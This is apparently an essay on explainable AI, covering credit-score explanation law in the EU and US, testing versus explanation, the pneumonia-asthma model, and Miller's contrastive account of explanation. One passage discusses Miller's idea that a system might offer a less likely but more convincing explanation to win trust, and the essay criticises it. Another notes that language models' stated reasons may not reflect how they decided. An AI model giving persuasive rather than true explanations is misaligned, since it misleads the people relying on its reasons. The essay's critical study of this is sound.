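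Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court added that the complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. A printout of a neural network's weights would clearly fail, even though it is accurate. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The lender could meet that standard with one sentence: "Without the missed payment you would have scored 80, and without the existing loan 70, which is the score we require."

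This is easy for the lender because a short explanation of its model can also be true. With a large network, the requirements "concise" and "actually applied" may be hard to meet together. A separate program can produce a short list of reasons, but the list may not be faithful to the network. Lipton asked in 2016 how anyone could prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing". The expert's proposal to compare CK's score with other people's was one practical answer, but the Court did not include this comparison in its account of what the person must receive. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. So in some cases an official, rather than the person affected, will have to check whether the explanation is true.

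The Court also held that a country may not exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule, as Austrian law did. It required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable result the company had sent to CK.

CK's case involved two companies, one that calculated the score and one that refused the contract. The law firm Arthur Cox writes in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a 2023 ruling had already settled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Without that rule, each company could have said the other was responsible.

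The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk, official text as amended in July 2026), people can demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness. If a loan officer considers the model's score and then refuses the loan, the applicant might have a right under Article 86 but not under the GDPR.

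Article 86 has no starting date of its own, so it falls under the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, lawmakers postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Those rules were originally due to apply on the same date, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, they will apply to credit scoring and other listed uses from 2 December 2027. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it concluded that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect while no system counts as high-risk. Its slides are reproduced in *Omnibus VII* (2025), a working document from the Council of the European Union. The same reasoning fits the law as adopted, so the right probably can't help anyone before December 2027.

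It may not help many people afterwards either. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law grants the same right, and an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that it may remain secondary to the GDPR. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, expects more from it, and insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. But "the main elements of the decision" is a vague phrase, and a company could read it as requiring much less than the Court required in CK's case.

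Congress has required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976, long before modern AI. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the reasoning of the time, that people benefit from learning that the problem is, for example, a recent change of job, rather than only that they do not meet the lender's standards. The reasons must be specific. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that telling applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, so "You scored 65 and needed 70" would break the rule.

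But the rule doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation and an official commentary on it, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons but doesn't specify how many.

The principal reasons depend on who the applicant is compared with. The commentary accepts various methods of choosing them, including finding the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Suppose that those who just passed have an average income of 27,000 euros and lose 5 points for their payment records. Our applicant has 3 points more than they do for income but loses 10 points more for missed payments, if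 the five points from the interaction count as part of the payment record. The letter would give the payment record as the reason. Now suppose that all applicants together have an average income of 45,000 euros and lose 12 points for their payment records. Compared with them, our applicant is 15 points behind on income and only 3 behind on payments, so the letter would give income as the reason. Both letters would be true, but an applicant who received the second might never discover a billing error.

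In a 2022 circular on how the duty applies to complex models, the CFPB said that lenders may not use an algorithm that leaves them unable to give specific reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) then dealt with lenders that tick reasons on a standard form even when those are not the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a newsletter from the law firm WBK, reports the withdrawal of multiple items on credit refusals that involve AI. The withdrawals removed the agency's interpretation but did not change the regulation, which still requires every lender to give specific reasons.

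### The case for testing instead

Several philosophers doubt that people need explanations for most of these purposes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that people should judge medical AI as they judge drugs, by carefully testing its accuracy and reliability for a particular use. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they have given lithium to patients with bipolar disorder for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. They were justified in doing so because they had evidence that the drugs worked.

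Medicine also has examples of explanations that misled people. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to patients who had survived a heart attack. They had good reason to, because irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with sudden death and the drugs reduced them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. Doctors had been confident in the treatment because they understood part of the mechanism, and they needed a test to discover that it was killing their patients.

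Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) generalises the objection. People value interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, and Krishnan argues that they can often achieve these ends in other ways. For example, they can look for discrimination by examining the training data and comparing a model's outcomes for different groups. In the example of the 200 false missed payments, this comparison would find the problem that 200 individual explanations would miss.

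In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect a double standard in demands for transparent AI. They review evidence that people are often unaware of what influenced their own decisions, and argue that some proposals for regulating AI demand more transparency than human officials provide. They would ask a machine for the kind of reasons people give each other, which mention beliefs and aims, rather than an account of its internal architecture.

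The American duty to give reasons for credit decisions applies equally to a loan officer who decides by judgement and a lender that uses a model, whereas the GDPR right is specific to automated decisions. One could defend this stricter treatment of machines on the grounds that a prejudiced loan officer affects only the people who come to that officer, while a faulty model repeats its mistake for every applicant. But this is at least as good an argument for more testing. A lender can run its model on thousands of imaginary applicants in a few seconds and change one feature at a time, which nobody can do with a loan officer.

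How well testing can replace explanation depends on the goal. Testing is probably better for measuring discrimination, and a good record on similar cases may be enough for someone deciding whether to follow a prediction. It helps much less when a person wants to contest a refusal. Even if a lender proved that its model is right 95% of the time, an applicant with a false entry in their file would still not know what to dispute. Nor can a record of successful predictions replace an explanation for a scientist whose goal is to understand a pattern.

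When an applicant wants advice on getting a different outcome, testing and explaining are mostly the same thing. To find out what would have changed the decision, one alters the application and runs the model again, which is a test. The result is the explanation the applicant wants, and the kind of statement the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case. London's and Krishnan's objection is therefore most convincing against the demand to know a model's internal workings, and weaker against the demand for reasons.

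### The asthma patients

The usual reply to these philosophers is that a test can find only what somebody has thought to test for. The best-known example is the pneumonia model that assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were in danger and which could safely recover at home. The most accurate was a neural network. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, it assigned the higher risk to the first 86% of the time. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features, did so 77% of the time.

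Another program, trained on the same records, produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The rule was true of the records, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

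An ordinary accuracy test could not have revealed this. Developers usually test a model on records kept out of training, and here those records came from hospitals that gave asthma patients intensive care. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 asthma patients die with intensive care and that 150 would die without it. A model that predicts a 5% risk for these patients would exactly match the death rate in the test records. But if a hospital sent them all home because of that prediction, 100 more of them would die.

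London can answer that this is the wrong kind of test. Drug companies get a drug approved by giving it to some patients and not to others and comparing the results, not by showing that it fits old records. A similar trial of the model would measure what happens when doctors act on its predictions, so it could detect the danger to asthma patients. The comparison with aspirin and lithium therefore supports testing by trial. But trials are slower and more expensive than tests on old records, and in this case some of the patients might have died.

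Even a trial might not be enough. Suppose the model also improves care for everyone else, perhaps by freeing beds in intensive care, and this prevents 120 deaths. Total deaths then fall by 20, and the trial appears to be a success. The researchers would see the 100 additional deaths among asthma patients only if they counted those patients separately. They might well do that for asthma, but they can't for every combination of features. With 46 features, roughly the number in the pneumonia records, there are 1,035 pairs and more than 15,000 groups of three.

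The researchers did not use the neural network, despite its accuracy. They could have corrected it for asthma once they knew about the problem, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that they would not know to correct. This is what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness. The stated goal was to predict deaths, but the real goal was to decide who needed a hospital bed, and nobody could list all the ways the two might differ.

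The case is weaker evidence for explaining opaque models than people often take it to be. The researchers found the problem without explaining the neural network. They read a different model that they had trained on the same data, and inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern. The readable rule in that model led them to suspect asthma. Once somebody has that suspicion, it is enough to run the network twice on the same patient's details, once with asthma and once without.

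The doctors' suspicion also depended on their knowledge of asthma, which the rule contradicted. If the program had reported a lower risk for patients with an unfamiliar blood test result, the doctors would have had no reason to object and might have seen the rule as a discovery.

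## What people accept as an explanation: Miller's account

The rule about asthma was useful to the doctors because it contradicted something they already believed. This fits Miller's account, in which people mostly ask for an explanation when something unexpected happens. Miller surveyed over 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and argues that AI researchers should build on them instead of trusting their own sense of what a good explanation is.

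Few explainable AI researchers at the time drew on research into how people explain things. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) reviewed the reading list of a workshop on the subject. Of the 17 relevant papers, 11 cited no experimental research on how people explain things, and only one derived its method from such research. Ten of the 14 papers that had a method to evaluate reported no evaluation based on human behaviour. The sample is tiny, but other researchers compiled the list, so Miller and colleagues could not have picked the papers to suit their argument.

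Miller draws four main conclusions from the survey. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect to hear one or two causes, not all of them. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. And they explain things to each other in conversation, so what counts as a good explanation depends on what the listener already knows.

"Explanation" can mean a process of thought, the product of that process or a social process. The process of thought is what a loan officer does when they look at a score of 65 and settle on the missed payment as the reason. The product is the sentence "You missed a payment." The social process is the exchange in which the officer (the *explainer*) tells this to the applicant (the *explainee*), who may reply that they never missed one.

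### Fact and foil

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) uses the example of someone asking why Elmo drank the water. "Because he was thirsty" is a good answer if the alternative was to drink nothing. It is a bad answer if the alternative was tea, because thirst would have been just as good a reason to drink tea. "Because he hates tea" would then be better.

The *fact* is the outcome that occurred, and the *foil* is the alternative outcome that someone contrasts it with, such as an approval instead of a refusal. The terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who is not the Lipton who wrote about simulatability. A foil differs from the alternative cause that someone imagines when asking what would have happened without the missed payment.

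Miller illustrates the idea with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods by five features.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

A user asks why the program labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle. The answer is that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six, with no mention of eyes or wings. A full explanation of the label "spider", without a foil, would need all five features, because the program uses the label only when all five match.

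The right answer depends on the foil. A picture shows a fly rather than a beetle because the animal has five eyes instead of two. The number of legs is irrelevant here because flies and beetles both have six. If the question is why the picture shows a bee rather than a fly, the answer is that the animal has a stinger and four wings.

But the foil does not always narrow the explanation much. In the table, flies and beetles differ in only one feature, while spiders and beetles differ in four. For spiders and beetles, the foil rules out only the stinger, so something else has to explain why the answer mentions legs and not eyes or wings.

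A contrastive answer also does not always show how to get the foil. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, formalizes the example with a model that labels any combination of features not in the table "unknown". If only the spider's number of legs is changed, to six, the program outputs "unknown" rather than "beetle". Changing the fly's number of eyes to two, however, does produce "beetle".

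The formal model follows a rule that Peter Lipton calls the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. The philosopher Dennis Temple had objected that "Why P rather than Q?" means only "Why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about two facts together. Lipton replied that answering the two questions takes different amounts of knowledge. In Miller's version, someone who knows only that the animal has four wings can say why it is a bee rather than a fly, but cannot give all the causes of its being a bee.

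The foil can also be something that really happened in another case. Miller separates "rather than" questions, in which the foil is imaginary, from "but" questions, which compare two real events. The applicant with an income of 30,000 euros, one missed payment and an existing loan could ask several "but" questions about the same refusal:

- "Why did you refuse me but approve my neighbour?" If the neighbour has the same income and an existing loan but has never missed a payment, the neighbour scored 50 + 30 = 80, because a loan takes off points only when there is also a missed payment. The answer is the missed payment.
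- "Why did you refuse me but approve my sister?" If the sister also has a missed payment and a loan but earns 40,000 euros, she scored 75. The answer is income.
- "Why did you refuse me this year but approve me last year?" If the applicant had no loan last year and was otherwise the same, they scored 70 then. The answer is the loan.

All three answers are true, but each answers only its own question. Sometimes the difference is in the model rather than the applicant. For example, the lender may have retrained the model since last year, so that an application that succeeded then would fail now. Miller's most general definition covers this case because it allows explanations based on changes in the model's formula as well as in its inputs.

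### Listing the causes is not yet explaining

All this requires a way to tell what the causes are. Miller uses a definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which starts from a model of how each variable gets its value from the others. The lender's formula is such a model. A set of facts is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts are true and the outcome really happened.
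2. If the facts had been different, the outcome would not have happened. In checking this, one may hold some other variables at the values they really had.
3. The set contains nothing superfluous.

For the refused applicant, the missed payment, the loan and the income each meet all three conditions. The missed payment and the loan as a pair do not, since either is enough without the other.

Holding other variables fixed lets us deal with backup causes. Miller mentions a car that one person unlocks with a key, when another person's remote control would otherwise have unlocked it. The key counts as the cause even though the door would have ended up unlocked without it. The remote did not in fact unlock the door, and if we hold that fixed and take away the key, the door stays locked.

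Some outcomes have only joint causes. Suppose a different lender refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or a court judgment on file, and an applicant has both. Removing only one would not change the decision, but removing both would lead to approval. Under the later version of the definition, which Miller adopts, the bankruptcy and the judgment together are the cause of the refusal.

Such a definition is hard to check. The pneumonia records had about 46 features, which can form some 70 trillion different sets. Miller suggests that a program could shorten the search as people do, by first considering the causes a person would likely think of.

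Miller argues that *causal attribution*, which means finding the causes and displaying them, is only one part of explaining, and often the easiest. A screen that listed income, missed payment and existing loan as the causes of the refusal would give a correct attribution. But the applicant who wanted to know why this year's result differed from last year's would still have to work that out alone, which few people could do with a large network.

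Halpern and Pearl have a separate definition of explanation that depends on what the explainee knows, which they represent as the set of situations the person still considers possible. An explanation is a fact that the person was unsure of and that lets them identify the cause once they learn it. Suppose the arthropod program outputs "unknown" for a spider that has lost a leg, and the user knows only that the animal has eight eyes and no stinger. The explanation is that it has seven legs. If the user asks why the output was "unknown" rather than "spider", the contrastive version adds that a spider needs eight legs.

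Under this definition, someone who can already deduce the cause cannot receive an explanation, because there is nothing left to tell them. The definition also requires that an explanation contain no more than is necessary. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) lists this as a problem, because longer explanations are often better. An applicant who hears about both the missed payment and the loan hears more than the minimum, but learns two ways the result could have been different.

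### How people choose among causes

Most events have far too many causes to mention. For an experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident. Miller reports that it contains over 20 events and 30 causes. In the story, Mr Jones drives through a yellow light, and a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. In one version Mr Jones has taken an unusual route home, and in another he has taken his usual route but left early.

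Participants imagined that they belonged to Mr Jones's family and completed a sentence beginning "If only". They tended to change whatever was abnormal in the version they had read, either the unusual route or the early departure. When other participants were given the same facts about the accident but imagined that they belonged to the teenager's family, they more often changed something the teenager had done.

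People also prefer causes that somebody could have controlled. In another experiment, a Mr Bianchi comes home late to find his wife unconscious, and she later dies. Four things delayed him, including heavy traffic and his own decision to stop at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly chose to undo the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was unusual for him. A related study included several stops, all under the man's control, such as visiting his parents and buying a burger. Participants were more likely to name a stop as a cause if they considered it inappropriate, as with the burger.

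People also tend to leave out causes they take for granted. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 partly because there was oxygen in the air, but nobody would offer this as the explanation. Oxygen is present at every shuttle launch, while faulty seals are rare, so people cite the seals even though the oxygen is the more certain cause.

This is one of Miller's reasons for saying that probabilities "probably don't matter". Miller accepts that an explanation should be true or likely, but argues that the most likely explanation is often not the one people find best, and that a statistic by itself rarely satisfies them. Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist, asked people to explain a patient's symptoms by either one disease or a combination. They tended to choose the single disease even when the figures they had implied that the combination was more likely, and switched only when it was much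 more likely.

Miller gives an example of a statistic that fails as an explanation. A student asks why they got 50% in an exam. Hearing that most students got about 50% doesn't help, because the student wants to know what was wrong with their answers.

With trained models, though, a statistic can be a cause. Miller borrows an example about a bag of red balls. The fact that all the balls in the bag are red explains why somebody drew a red ball from it, but not why that ball is red, which is presumably because somebody painted it. Similarly, the fact that people with missed payments often fail to repay doesn't explain why they fail to repay, but it does explain why the lender's model has a penalty for missed payments, because training set the penalty to fit that pattern.

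### Explanation as conversation

People explaining something in conversation normally try not to repeat what the other person already knows. In one experiment, people read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a fight at school. They then explained the assault to a partner, who was really one of the researchers. Some were told that the partner already knew about George's character, and others that the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. The participants chose causes they thought the partner had not heard about.

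Miller relies here on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who argues that explanations follow the rules the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for all cooperative conversation. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, give as much information as the other person needs and no more, keep to what is relevant, and be clear. The same rules apply to explanations presented visually, such as a chart on a screen.

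Breaking the rule about relevance wastes the listener's time and can also weaken the effect of the relevant facts. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student named David, who studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants who also received irrelevant facts about David made less extreme predictions than those who did not. They expected better grades if he studied for 3 hours and worse grades if he studied for 31. They seem to have assumed that the extra facts mattered because somebody had chosen to include them. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts had been picked at random. A display that lists all 46 features of a pneumonia patient, most of which have a tiny influence, could make the two or three that decided the prediction seem less important.

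An explainee can also question the explanation itself. In Miller's imaginary dialogue, after the program mentions the eight legs, the user asks how it knows that there are eight, and it highlights them in the picture. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled as spiders. Finally, the user points out that an octopus also has eight legs, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. A program that could only display a list of features with their weights could not have answered any of these follow-up questions.

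### What a system would need

To explain its predictions in this way, a system would need to identify the foil. It could ask the user, as the MYCIN expert system did in effect by accepting questions of the form "Why didn't you do X?" When asking is impossible, Miller suggests using the normal case as a default. A patient who asks why a program diagnosed glaucoma would then hear how they differ from a typical patient without it. This may fail if the patient had something else in mind, such as last year's result. Guessing is even harder when there are many possible outputs, because a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories has 999 possible foils for every prediction.

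The system would also need a causal model of its own decision. Miller doubts that the algorithm that made the decision is the best source for explanations, and proposes a second, more abstract model used only for explanation. This model could record, for example, when the program detected legs and when it assigned a category. Miller accepts that the second model may be only an approximation. An explanation drawn from it could therefore cite a difference that played no part in the prediction.

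The arthropod example hides a deeper difficulty, because Miller chose five features that people have words for. A network that classifies photographs receives pixels, and may have no step that corresponds to counting legs. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, show how a common way to produce a contrastive answer can then go wrong. The method searches for the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different output. For a loan, it might find that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have led to approval, which anyone can understand. For a photograph, it may produce a faint pattern that nobody can see but that makes the network confidently give the wrong label. Researchers call such an altered picture an *adversarial example*, and regard it as evidence of a flaw in the network.

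Browne and Swift point to research in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to produce at least one wrong label. Citing that pixel as the explanation is contrastive and as selective as possible, but it explains nothing to a person, so the trouble is not that the change is spread over too many pixels. They conclude that a contrastive explanation works only if the features it mentions mean something to the person receiving it.

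Even with a foil and a set of causes in understandable terms, the system would need a rule for choosing among the causes and a record of what the explainee knows. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, a program built in the early 1990s to explain complex subjects through dialogue, kept such a record. It estimated a user's level of expertise, asked whether they knew particular things, inferred what else they probably knew, and adapted its explanations as it went along. Miller finds that the newer research on machine learning had largely dropped this kind of interaction, perhaps because such interaction was easier to build around the hand-written rules of earlier systems.

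### Does every question have a foil?

The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber think that some why-questions have no foil. In their view, people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, but they can also ask a "plain fact" question out of curiosity about how something fits into the world. A good answer to a plain-fact question would trace an unbroken chain of causes through time. There may be other kinds of explanation too. Weber and Van Bouwel (2009) note in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts* that philosophers have often recognised several types, including one that shows how a fact fits into a unified picture of the world instead of giving its causes.

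*Explanation's Many Contrasts* replies that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" seems to have no foil but can be rephrased as a contrastive question without any apparent change in meaning. The obvious foil is that Adam did not eat it. This may save the claim that every why-question is contrastive, but it makes the claim much less useful. Miller reports Peter Lipton's argument that explaining why P happened rather than not happening requires all the causes of P. A system asked such a question would again have to give all five features of the spider.

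For designers, it matters more that people ask many questions that do not begin with "why". In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2022) describe more than 50 questions that users ask about AI systems, based on interviews with 20 designers who worked on 16 applications. The questions fall into nine categories, of which "why" and "why not" are only two. Some of the others are closely related, such as what would have to change for a different prediction. But users also ask how well the system performs, what data it was trained on and what they can do with its output, and contrasting the prediction with a foil does not answer those questions.

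Miller can reply that the review never claimed to cover them, since it deals with "everyday" explanations of particular events and leaves out most of the literature on scientific explanation. This defence is fair, but the review's scope limits what the four findings can show about explainable AI in general. The psychological experiments concern what ordinary people say and prefer when they talk about accidents, illnesses and fights, whereas an auditor has to find things an ordinary listener would not think to ask about.

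The 200 people with a false missed payment on file could each get a correct, short and relevant answer without anyone discovering the billing fault. An auditor might do better to contrast groups, asking why the lender refuses so many people in one district but so few in the next. Foils can therefore be useful in an audit too, but the auditor has to know which groups to compare, and would want every difference between them, not just the one or two that make the most appealing explanation.

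### When a chosen cause misleads

The way people select causes can produce a misleading answer even to an everyday question. Most people would attribute the refusal to the missed payment, because it is unusual, the applicant could presumably have avoided it, and it breaks a rule. The existing loan has none of these qualities, especially if half of all borrowers have one. But the loan is the cause the applicant can still change, and an applicant who heard only about the missed payment might never think of paying off the loan.

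The preference for deliberate acts could also mislead people. In an experiment Miller describes, participants rated "ice on the road" as a better explanation of an accident when the ice came from water someone had sprayed on purpose than when it came from a storm. Miller suggests that a program could prioritise features that represent intentional events, because people would find its explanations more intuitive. In the lender's case, this would again favour the missed payment, and if that entry was a billing error, the explanation would suggest a deliberate act that never happened.

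An explanation that follows Miller's second finding is deliberately incomplete, but his review also contains evidence against leaving too much out. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in how correct and complete they were. People formed the most accurate picture of how the recommender worked when the explanations were both correct and complete. Correct but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to the most requests for clarification.

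The two results may be compatible. Kulesza's participants were trying to understand a system they would use repeatedly, which is a different task from finding out why one event occurred. Requests for clarification are also a problem only if they can't be answered. In a conversation, an explainer can start with one cause and add others when asked. An applicant can't question a refusal letter, so the letter probably ought to contain more than a loan officer would say at first.

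### Informing or persuading

The explainer and the explainee may want different things. Miller notes that if an explanation is meant to make people trust a system, persuading them that a decision was right could sometimes matter more than telling them its true cause. Miller writes that it might be better to give "a less likely explanation that is more convincing" if this leads people to act in some positive way, and later recommends that a system built to create trust treat simplicity and agreement with people's existing beliefs as at least as important as likelihood.

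This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account. Grice's first rule is to say only what one believes to be true, and Hilton treats truth as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. An explanation that fits what people already believe is also the least likely to reveal a mistake like the one about asthma.

Miller's partial answer is that people may see through the attempt. They interpret an explanation in light of what they think the explainer wants, and someone who distrusts a system's decisions will probably distrust its explanations too. In an experiment by David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw, participants saw what happened in a car accident, then read an account of it that contained false assumptions. They later remembered some of these assumptions as facts when the account came from a neutral bystander, but not when it came from one of the drivers.

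That offers some protection against a lender's letter, since everyone knows the lender has an interest in the matter, but less against a computer program that people take to be neutral. If they treat the program as a bystander rather than as the driver, they may absorb the false assumptions in its explanation. The findings about which explanations people accept could therefore help a designer make a true explanation easier to understand or a false one convincing. People's acceptance of an explanation doesn't show whether it is true, so somebody has to compare it with the model.

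## The argument that learned models need separate explanation methods

Anyone can check an explanation of the lender's model in about a minute by putting the applicant's numbers into the formula. Nobody can check an explanation of a large neural network this way, or work one out by reading the network. Many researchers conclude that such a model needs a separate, post-hoc explanation method. Lundberg and Lee (2017) make nearly this argument in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", but that a complex model is too hard to understand to serve as its own explanation, so people must use a simpler "explanation model" instead.

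Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues give a fuller version of this argument in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026). They trained neural networks on people's recipe preferences and used a second program to approximate the networks with logical rules. They chose this approach because accurate models are hard to understand even for their developers, regulations call for explanations, and transparent models are often less accurate, whereas a post-hoc method leaves the original model unchanged.

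### Five premises

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A trained model returns an output and no reason for it.
2. Reading the model's parameters does not show a person what caused the output.
3. Somebody needs to know the cause.
4. A model that people can read would not do the job as well.
5. A separate method reports the cause truly.

Therefore, a separate method must supply the explanation.

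The conclusion doesn't follow without the fifth premise, which people who make the argument usually leave out. A program that printed a plausible but false reason for every refusal would not give anyone the cause they need. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) accepts something like the fourth premise for large language models, on the grounds that nobody can replace one with a decision tree, but still rejects the argument. Leonelli thinks the usual methods approximate a system's outputs, not its reasoning.

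The third premise is true for only some purposes, since testing the model is sometimes enough. The fourth and fifth depend on how well readable models perform and how accurate the separate methods are. The first two can be checked using the lender's formula.

### An output without a reason

The first premise is true of the lender's model, which returns only 65. But it would also be true if a loan officer had made up the formula without any training data. A tax table also returns an amount without a reason, and MYCIN could answer WHY only because its programmers had added that feature. The premise applies to functions in general, whether or not they are learned.

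Language models are a partial exception, since they can print a reason along with a decision. However, that reason is also model output, and it may not describe how the model reached the decision.

The first premise also doesn't show, by itself, that a separate method is needed. If the output contains no reason, the reason has to come from somewhere else, but that could be the model itself. The loan officer who reads the formula and tells the applicant that the missed payment and the loan took off 15 points has used no separate method. The second premise is about whether this is possible for other models.

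### Reading the parameters

The second premise is not true of every trained model. The lender's formula is a trained model, and its parameters show exactly why the applicant scored 65. The rule about asthma that a program learned from the pneumonia records also showed exactly how asthma affected the program's predictions.

Programs that people write by hand can be opaque too. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) discusses climate models, which researchers assemble from smaller models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and clouds. To make the pieces work together, they add "kludges", local repairs with no theoretical motivation. After enough of these, a program that people wrote line by line may no longer follow any algorithm they can state. Learning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make a model unreadable.

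A model's size can make it unreadable. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict the first-year grades of American law students. Like the lender's model, it had only three features, all with ordinary meanings: the student's race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. But it had 941 weights, and although that is tiny compared with the networks behind current AI, Wachter and colleagues already considered it a challenge to convey what went on inside.

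Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, agree with Lipton that even a linear formula becomes unreadable if it has enough features. Belle and Papantonis nevertheless sort models by type in a table that marks post-hoc explanation as "not needed" for linear models, decision trees and rule-based models.

The other requirement is that the features mean something to the reader. Suppose the lender used this formula instead:

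s = 50 + A − 10B − 5BC

Here, A, B and C are numbers that another program computed by combining hundreds of facts about a person's spending. The formula is as short as the original and the arithmetic is as easy. A loan officer could truthfully tell an applicant that B and C took off 15 points, but neither the officer nor the applicant would know what the applicant had done to lose them.

Browne and Swift hold that an explanation needs meaningful features, but they don't require a model's numbers to match human concepts exactly. In their view, whether a unit inside an image network means "whiskers" depends on how reliably its activity correlates with what English speakers call whiskers. The second premise therefore depends partly on what researchers have found out so far. A network could become more readable as people learn what its parts respond to, even if its weights don't change.

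Learning does matter indirectly, because training makes it easy to produce enormous functions whose parts have no labels. Nobody chose the individual weights of a neural network. In a hand-written program, by contrast, someone had a reason for each line, even if only to prevent a crash, and it may still be possible to ask them what it was.

The second premise would be more accurate if it were limited to models that are too large for a person to follow or whose parts mean nothing to that person. Reading the parameters of such a model doesn't show the person what caused a prediction. Most of the models people ask about today are like this, but not all trained models are.

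### Opaque to whom

A model can be opaque to one person and clear to another. Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). A company may keep its model secret. The person may lack the training to read it. Or the model may work at a scale and in a way that does not match how even skilled people reason.

The refused applicant could face the first two obstacles even with the lender's four-parameter formula. If the lender treats the formula as a trade secret, as Dun & Bradstreet did with its credit assessment, the remedy is to disclose it. If the applicant can't read formulas, a loan officer can go through the sum with them. Neither problem calls for a post-hoc method. The argument for separate methods depends on the mismatch of scale and reasoning. A company that cites its model's complexity when the real obstacle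 is secrecy is giving the wrong reason.

In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif distinguishes opacity as a property of an AI system from opacity that depends on what people are in a position to know. Opacity from secrecy or lack of training is clearly of the second kind. Opacity from scale arguably is too, but people differ so little in their ability to survey a billion weights that it is natural to call the network itself opaque.

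Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency that a system can lack even for skilled people with full access to it. *Functional transparency* means knowing the rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* means knowing how the program's code carries out those rules. *Run transparency* means knowing what happened in a particular run, including the data and hardware involved.

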